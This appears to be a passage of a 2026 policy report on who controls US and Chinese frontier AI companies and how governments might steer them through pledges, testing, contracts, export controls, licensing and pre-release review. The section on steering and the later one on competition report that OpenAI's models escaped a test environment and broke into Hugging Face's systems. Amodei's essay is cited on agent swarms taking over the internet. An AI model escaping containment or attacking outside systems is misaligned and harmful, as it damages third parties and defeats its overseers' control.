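# Government deals with frontier AI companies in the United States and China, and whether either government can steer the transition

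## Who controls frontier AI companies, and what governments can use to change it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train them, nearly all in the United States and China, and their managers decide when to start a training run and when to release or withdraw a model. If AI systems come to do much of the work and research that people do now, the economies and political systems that people run will change too. The companies' decisions will strongly affect the pace of that change, which this report calls the transition. During 2026 both governments became more involved with the companies through pledges, testing, contracts, export orders and approvals. Whether that involvement lets either government steer the transition depends partly on who controls the companies today.

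In an ordinary company, the chief executive makes the decisions, a board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board. At each of the five leading American developers, however, founders, a foundation or a trust chooses most of the directors, and public shareholders have little say.

### The American companies

Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation held only 26 percent of the stock at that point. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, a power that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when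 they allowed the restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

It is unclear how independently the Foundation uses these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by legal advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. It found no public evidence that any staff were assigned to help the committee oversee the company. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, expected the listing by early 2027. OpenAI has not yet confirmed that the committee would keep its rights after the listing.

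Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control between its founders and a trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. Any four of them can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The share lapses if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

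The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves; they would have to elect directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trustees with the support of employees, who hold a special class of voting shares. If that is right, the trust is a much weaker check on the company when its founders and employees agree.

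Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, the Associated Press reported. The sale transferred almost no control. Public shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the vote however many shares they buy, and Anthropic told them in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote." Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

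The filings did add information. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the November 10 version lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Managers still have to earn or raise that money even though shareholders cannot outvote them, and a long pause in releases would make that harder. In September, Amodei had called for slower AI progress.

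The remaining three companies have simpler structures, with no foundation or trust over them. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of the votes through high-vote shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes, according to Benzinga. Elon Musk combined xAI, the developer of the Grok models, with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk controls the outcome of shareholder votes. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* put his share of the vote at 85 percent before the initial public offering.

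About 25 people have the final corporate say over the five companies, counting the founders with controlling votes, Anthropic's four sitting trustees and the ten or so directors of the OpenAI Foundation. A government therefore has few people to persuade, but it can't rely on a shareholder revolt to pressure them.

### The Chinese companies

Private Chinese developers publish nothing like an American prospectus, so outsiders rely on corporate registries, investors' disclosures and press reports, some of them now old. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of. He held about 84 percent of DeepSeek, according to registry records from early 2025. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. In 2024 Alibaba disclosed a stake of about 36 percent in Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably reduced it.

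Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of its senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the board, so its public shareholders, too, own most of the company without choosing who runs it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private. Its representatives told the US Congress in 2023 that global investors owned about 60 percent, its founder Zhang Yiming about 20 percent, and employees the rest.

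Alibaba and ByteDance have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Chinese citizens or entities own the firms that hold the operating licenses, and a set of contracts passes the profits and, on paper, control to the offshore parent. Those contracts work only if Chinese courts and regulators honor them. Foreign investors may own most of the parent, but the engineers, the licenses and much of the computing equipment are in China, so the Chinese government can exert control over them without owning shares.

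### Votes and profits

A control right is a power to decide what a company does, such as a vote, a board seat or a veto, while a profit right is a claim on the money it makes. At the frontier companies the two are almost completely separate, though people often treat them as the same thing when they talk about who owns AI.

Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares carry votes but no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has full economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders' ordinary holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. That is roughly a tenth of the company, yet the founders hold a majority of the votes. OpenAI's early dealings with Microsoft also separated investment from control. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024 in return for a capped share of future profits,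 but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* recounts.

A government that took 5 percent of an AI company in non-voting shares would make money if the company did well, but the shares would give it no say in the company's decisions. With a single share that carried a veto, it could stop a sale or a release, even if it never received a dividend.

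People with formal control of a company can also be forced to reverse their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back and two of the three directors who had voted to fire him had resigned, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Microsoft had no vote on the board, but OpenAI could hardly run without Microsoft's money and computers, or without its own staff. A government with a formal veto would face pressure from the same groups.

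### From pledges to takeover

States have many ways to shift these decisions. The order below runs from weak to strong by how much each lever can move.

A pledge leaves every decision with the company, which puts its reputation behind a promise. Six companies made such a pledge in September 2026, when they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. A testing agreement lets officials learn about a model before the public does, but the company still decides whether to release it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the Commerce Department made such agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that lets the National Security Agency determine which models are advanced enough for review,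 although developers submit them voluntarily.

Governments can use purchasing to change a company's terms of use. They can set conditions on what they buy, and a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the sale. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 6 that empowers agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. But governments also depend on their suppliers. The US government supplies a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, yet SpaceX warned investors that it might put its own plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work.

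A security designation goes further, because it lets the government decide whether other buyers may deal with the company. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, which bars or discourages agencies and contractors from using its products. Klare writes that many agencies kept using Claude anyway. According to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

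Export controls let a government decide which foreign customers an AI company can serve, and release controls let it decide whether the company can publish a model at all. The US government turned to this kind of power with an export directive in June 2026, and China has its own approvals for foreign deals and model releases. Timing matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so a government that objects after publication cannot withdraw them.

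An equity stake gives a government only as much control over a company's decisions as its votes allow, and the 5 percent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed with Washington may give it none. A golden share gives the state a veto or board rights over named decisions, however small the holding. A state-backed investor has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with a board seat attached. Under licensing, the company may not train or release a model until the state agrees. In an outright takeover, the state appoints the managers and controls every decision.

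The ranking reflects how much each lever can do, but a weaker lever may have more effect than a stronger one if a government uses it more aggressively. For example, Hegseth's label put far more pressure on Anthropic than a passive shareholding would have.

Together, the middle levers can amount to soft nationalization, a gradual shift of control to the state through contracts, stakes, vetoes and security rules, without a takeover. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization in this sense has already begun, and counts subsidies, public wealth funds and compute allocation among its instruments, along with export controls and vetoes. This list is too broad, because a subsidy without conditions or a passive fund ties the state's fortunes to the company without giving the state control over its decisions. Kalash also warns that a government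 with shares in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it, so a passive fund may even weaken the state's control. A better way to tell whether soft nationalization is happening is to identify decisions that a company could make alone last year but cannot now.

### What counts as steering

A government steers if it can learn what the companies are building, decide in time, make them comply, and do all this for a stated public end. All four are necessary, so moving a decision to the state is not enough by itself.

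A government that relies on AI companies' reports cannot learn of an incident before the companies do, and they do not always know what their models have done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

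A government decides in time if it decides while the choice is still open. The court ruled on Anthropic's designation about six months after Hegseth announced it, and by the autumn OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Compliance has to be visible in what companies do. A government may struggle to get compliance even from its own departments, as it did with the agencies that kept using Claude. Steering, unlike control alone, requires a stated public goal. Officials who bend a company to a private or partisan purpose have power over it, but nobody can hold them to a goal they never announced. The following sections apply these four tests to Washington and Beijing.

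### Main events of 2026

- February–March: The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- May: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the Commerce Department.
- June 2: Trump signs an executive order on voluntary pre-release review.
- June 6: A presidential memorandum lets agencies drop AI suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.
- June: Washington issues an export directive to a frontier developer.
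- June 12: SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, begins trading.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- August 27: A federal court rules the designation of Anthropic unlawful.
- September 29: Trump and six companies sign the Accord.
- October 4: The White House announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence.
- October 26: Anthropic publishes its prospectus.
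- November 19: Anthropic's shares begin trading.

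## The case for leaving control with the companies

People who want governments to leave AI companies alone often conflate two arguments. One is that governments should not take control, because officials would use it badly and weaken the competition that corrects companies' mistakes. The other is that governments cannot steer AI, because they know too little and move too slowly. These claims need different evidence. A government that forces a company to keep an unprofitable factory open has power over that company, even if nobody in the government could direct a technology well. And someone who thinks officials will never understand AI in time may want to slow it down rather than leave it to the companies.

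### Why governments should not take control

Policy analyst Adam Thierer made a full version of this argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump administration were both discussing public stakes in AI companies, and he objects to partial stakes as well as outright ownership. He sees markets as a way to discover which designs and companies will succeed. Nobody knows this in advance, so many companies try different things, and the ones that fail lose money. In his view, if officials co-owned AI companies, they would have to decide which ones to support and which uses to allow, and the companies would have more reason to please officials than customers.

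In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), analysts at the libertarian Cato Institute, share Kalash's worry that a government with shares in a company would go easy on it. They add that a purchasing office may favor that company over its rivals, and they doubt that officials can tell which companies will last. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, before the press declared that Yahoo had won the search wars and wondered whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly.

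The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* describes three European companies with government shareholders. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent, so that it could defeat a plan for equal voting rights that the board supported. When Airbus hit a crisis in building the A380 airliner, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs. But Airbus also became Boeing's main rival, and R Street concedes that the result was mixed. R Street also blames Deutsche Telekom's slow broadband on the German state's shareholding, contrasting it with faster progress in Scandinavia. This comparison is weak, because the Norwegian and Swedish states also kept large stakes in their national telephone companies. The cases show that political owners interfere,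 but they don't show that the companies always do worse as a result.

A company may also want the government as an owner. In July a Wall Street Journal editorial, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, discussed why OpenAI's chief executive would offer Washington 5 percent of the company. OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030 and was taking in about $2 billion a month. The editors suspected that Altman hoped for cheaper loans, faster approvals and an implicit promise of rescue. OpenAI had also backed compulsory government review of new frontier models, and because rules usually hurt newcomers most, the editors thought the company might be building a "regulatory moat." They warned that it would face political interference in return for these favors, and cited the Trump administration's use of its veto at U.S. Steel to stop the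 closure of an Illinois plant.

Thierer's worry about free speech is specific to AI because a model produces answers and judgments, and an official with power over its developer could press for different ones. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, similarly fears centralized government AI. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he warned against nationalization.

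Nearly all of this evidence concerns government ownership. The R Street Institute essay opposes government shareholding but recommends broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead, so it does not settle whether officials should be able to test a model or block its release. Cato's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) goes further and argues for limiting the powers that agencies already have and relying on voluntary frameworks for safety. It points out that the June export controls on two Claude models led Anthropic to suspend both for all users. A sudden order can therefore disrupt customers even when the government owns no share of the company.

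### Dispersed knowledge

The claim that governments cannot steer AI rests on older theory. Imagining that an official had been responsible for Anthropic's decision about releasing Mythos helps to test that claim. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and described it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the company restricted it to a group of trusted partners.

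In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main problem of an economy is to use knowledge that nobody holds in full. Some of it is scientific, but much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room for more cargo. These facts change daily and are lost when they are combined into statistics, so a central planner never receives them. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must decide. They can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing the cause.

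To choose the best release date for Mythos, an official would need to know how much each business could gain from it and how fast each bank or hospital could repair its software. Much of this is the local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses his argument to deny that any federal agency could match the distributed intelligence of a free society.

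But a release decision also depends on facts that are much closer to scientific knowledge, such as whether a model can break into a particular browser. A tester can find that out in a laboratory, and Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge available. A developer also can't learn from prices that its model has become more dangerous to people who never bought it.

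The industry also looks unlike Hayek's market. He thought only a competitive industry could test his claims about business, and he called leaving the planning to organized industries monopoly. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and each did so once or twice a year. Releases have since sped up, but there are still only a few companies. They compete hard for customers, but most of the knowledge about an unreleased model is held by one company. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against government planning of how people use AI, but weak against government testing for a few specific dangers.

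### Acting too early or too late

Even expert officials face what *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) called the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

Before a model's release, officials have test results but little idea of what millions of users will do with it. Six months later they know far more, but by then companies have built products on the model and their customers would object to losing it. If the model's weights are open, officials cannot withdraw it at all, because they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

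The dilemma is less severe in practice. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that several decades of experience refute its extreme version. Regulators made civil aviation very safe without fully understanding how such complex systems fail. Aircraft and nuclear plants had few operators, all technically competent, and fear of accidents was so widespread that hardly anyone opposed strict control. Those conditions allowed engineers to build in several layers of protection.

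Frontier AI also has few operators, but people disagree about its main dangers and how serious they are. The article lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases, where a single name covers many activities and a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones. A rule about one capability of one class of models would avoid part of that difficulty.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. If forecasts will often be wrong, it makes sense to prefer decisions that can be reversed. Anthropic made such a decision when it restricted the release of Mythos, because it could learn from a small group of users and widen access later. A government could require staged release without predicting a model's effects, but it would still have to judge when each stage should end.

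### Rules that protect large companies

Even well-informed officials who act in time might write rules that serve the industry instead of the public. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture.

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for money, but new companies would arrive to share it, so existing companies do better to ask for limits on entry. The public loses more than the industry gains, but people cannot vote on every such question, and each loses too little to fight over it. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.

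If developers needed a license before each release, the tests and paperwork would cost a new company about as much as they would cost OpenAI, which could afford them far more easily. The licensing office would need engineers who understood frontier models, and would probably hire them from the companies it licensed. Its staff might come to see a threat to those companies as a threat to the public.

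Stigler's theory predicts less than his famous sentence suggests. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later argues that he treated an industry as a single bloc and could not easily explain the environmental laws of the 1970s, or why Congress soon removed many of the rules that had protected existing companies. Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as proof of capture, but the Carter administration and Congress abolished it, so voters' representatives can sometimes undo capture.

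Stigler's own figures also give some reason to doubt that regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest received 3.8 percent, because small companies had political influence beyond their size.

Industry has sometimes used its influence to weaken AI rules rather than add to them. Technology executives opposed a draft of the June executive order on pre-release review, and the White House postponed the signing. CSIS notes that the final version cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30. The weaker rule does little to keep newcomers out.

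Someone can also take regulatory capture seriously without rejecting all rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a safety rule may do more good than harm and still favor large companies. His example is American drug approval, whose costs established manufacturers can bear much better than small innovators can. For AI, then, the possibility that a license would shield large companies from competition is a drawback to weigh against whatever harm the license prevents.

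### The gap in pace

AI companies release new models every few months, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the four years before June 2026, AI models went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

A law passed in time may still address the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Agencies have trouble correcting such mistakes because changing a rule requires so many procedures that they often don't try, a problem lawyers call ossification.

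Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, combines the ossification argument with Hayek's and Stigler's and concludes that the law must not try to keep up with technology. He would rely on existing general law, including the law of contract, fraud, and tort (which lets people sue for harm). A judge can decide whether a company deceived a customer without a theory of language models.

If Congress had written a list of compulsory tests into law in 2023, the list might well have missed what made Mythos dangerous. But the pace argument applies mainly to statutes and formal rules. A president can use existing powers within days, as the June export controls showed, whether or not that order was wise. American states can also move faster than Congress. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes speed and closeness to local needs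 as the states' main strengths as regulators.

Dickinson's alternative is also slow, because courts act after someone has been harmed. A legislature can in principle reduce the delay by passing one general law in advance and letting an agency update the tests, but this also gives the agency more of the discretion that Stigler and Thierer distrust. A later section covers how quickly officials have acted on AI.

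### What supporters of binding rules reply

Amodei's essay is a strong reply because he accepts much of the theory. He gives Hayek's point and Collingridge's dilemma as reasons Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become definite enough for binding rules. He proposed that qualified third parties test all models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

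A follower of Stigler would suspect that these rules, too, would protect Anthropic from competitors. The computing threshold partly weakens that suspicion because it would exempt small developers, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would still have to comply. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, and its request does not prove that the rules would work. Still, its chief executive wants the government to have the power to block his own company's products, so he evidently doubts that competition and voluntary care are enough.

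Competition does the least for people who are not customers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many. A customer can leave a bad supplier, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems.

Dickinson's answer would be a lawsuit. A lawsuit works if the victim can find out who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. OpenAI was slow to recognize its models' part in the attack, and no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. But liability does have some effect on companies before any harm occurs. The Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column, argues that Anthropic held back Mythos to limit its liability, and expresses doubt that the government has a better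 solution. The Mythos release is good evidence for leaving such decisions to companies, but it is a single case, in which the company's interest happened to match the public's.

A government is also responsible for the consequences of doing nothing. If it leaves the decision alone, the few people who control the leading companies decide for everyone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that an agreement among the companies does not bind them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly argues that the Accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight.

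Winter and Bullock are sympathetic to markets and oppose strict rules now, but they note that nobody would leave private purchases of nuclear weapons to the market. They expect that governments will eventually have to regulate very powerful AI, and that an unprepared government will do it clumsily in a crisis. On this view, officials' ignorance is partly a result of earlier choices, because it takes years to hire experts and set up secure testing, and a government that never tries to learn will remain unable to steer the transition.

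### Leave it to the companies, or slow down

People who agree that governments can't keep up still disagree about what to do. Dickinson would leave AI to the companies and the courts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* starts from the same premise and argues that a government-built model would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Joel Thayer draws a more limited conclusion in his Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). He prefers the Accord to years of rulemaking, but also wants the president to make companies commit 75 percent of their computing power to serving users.

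Amodei also starts from the gap in pace, but his later essay called for slower gains in capability. Thayer reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed an open letter to "pace the frontier," out of concern about AI systems that build their own successors. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill that would impose an indefinite pause, create a cabinet department and set prison sentences of up to 20 years. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), pointing out that a pause would also shrink the profits Sanders had proposed to share with the public.

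Supporters of a pause have to believe that a government can enforce one, and that stopping a large training run is easier than judging how a model will affect society. This is plausible while only a few companies can afford such runs, although a pause in one country would leave its rivals free to continue. People who would leave AI to the companies have to believe that the companies' mistakes will stay small enough to correct. Markets can deal with a failed product, but because they correct mistakes after they happen, they are a bad way to handle a disaster that no one can undo.

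Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, partly because they fear the government would do it badly. They propose that officials decide in advance what level of automated AI research would be dangerous. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

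## The case for binding public oversight of private companies

Many people want frontier AI companies to stay private, but with a statute that gives a public body power over a few of their decisions. Aviation has a similar arrangement. An airline owns its aircraft and chooses its routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers. Supporters of this approach can agree with Thierer that officials should not pick winners, but unlike him, they think a company should not make the final decision about risks to people outside it.

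Supporters of binding oversight also prefer a statute to pressure from the White House. A statute covers companies that never signed a pledge, and it can set in advance what officials must prove and where a company can appeal. No such rules existed in June 2026, when an export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the company and the administration turned to a shared way of judging the flaws at issue only after the models had gone offline.

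### Who wants binding rules

Anthropic has asked for more government power over its own releases than most companies would. The framework Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's June essay would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for the four dangers Amodei listed, publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator criticize it.

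The framework is less definite than the essay is about the government's power to block a release. It lists several ways to arrange that power and would let legislators start with a lighter version. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a deployment. In September, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

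Advocacy groups trust the companies less. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked that, at a minimum, the government set the safety standards itself, independent audits be compulsory, and states stay free to pass stricter laws. The groups welcomed the companies' recent voluntary transparency but noted that the companies decide how much to disclose.

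Four days before that letter, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes his three-part plan. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The US government would, where necessary, waive antitrust law so that American companies could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down. According to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Amodei was not asking for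 a pause in training.

Anthropic could carry out only the first part alone, and it promised to do so. Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reshared his own 2023 warning, but made no commitment for xAI. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question about motives is fair, but Altman and Musk had endorsed a slower pace without accepting a regulator's power to impose one.

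### The bills and the state laws

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. The bill is numbered H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and in September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and adds duties for two groups of larger companies. The heaviest fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

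Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), which would require government access to models before release. A Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate on September 29. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying. Separate bipartisan talks had stalled by the same day, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

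Anthropic also wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text on October 16. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

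California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large frontier AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and fine those that do not. Neither law lets the state stop a company from releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills failed, and that the ones that passed were more modest and resembled what the industry already did.

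| Text | Status | Who examines models | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In a House committee in September 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Senate objection on September 29, 2026 | The National Security Agency | Nobody |
| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
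| Anthropic's October draft | Under revision | Evaluators without a license | A court, at the government's request |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |

### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a company needs the state's approval before it acts. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September is the strictest example. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would need to approve each advanced model before the public could use it. The department would have full access to the company's systems, staff and buildings to make its decisions. A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to hand over its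 technology for destruction. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a company could challenge a refusal in federal court under ordinary administrative law.

The licensing office can fail by never issuing licenses. The bill would freeze development of the most powerful systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president or Congress could extend the freeze indefinitely by withholding money. Supporters of a pause might accept that, but it should worry anyone who wants an office that works like the FAA, which does certify aircraft.

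The FRONTIER Act has a similar but much weaker requirement. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and has paid a fee. The fine for violations is $10,000 a day. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful statement, so the requirement creates a register of companies rather than a license.

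### Mandatory review before release

Warner's bill would give officials early access to a model but no power to block its release. A developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests that determine which models are capable enough to be covered. After testing, the NSA's director would share guidance with the company, which would decide whether to follow it. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

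A company that skipped the checkpoint would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available. In mid-2026 OpenAI took in about that much every two minutes. Unless courts imposed fines far above the minimum, a company in a hurry might treat them as a cost of business. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill, S. 2938, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing and set a minimum fine ten times as high, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee in September 2025.

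Review can also fail if 21 days is too short to find the problem, or if foreign spies steal weights from the agency that holds them. But it would correct a weakness in the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer publish its risk assessment of a new model on the day of release. By then, officials might have seen only the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and, for a developer outside the top tier, no licensed verifier would have looked at the model. If the model's weights are open, review after release is too late. To steer, the government needs both the early knowledge that Warner's bill provides and the power that the FRONTIER Act provides, and neither bill guarantees both.

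### Power to halt a release

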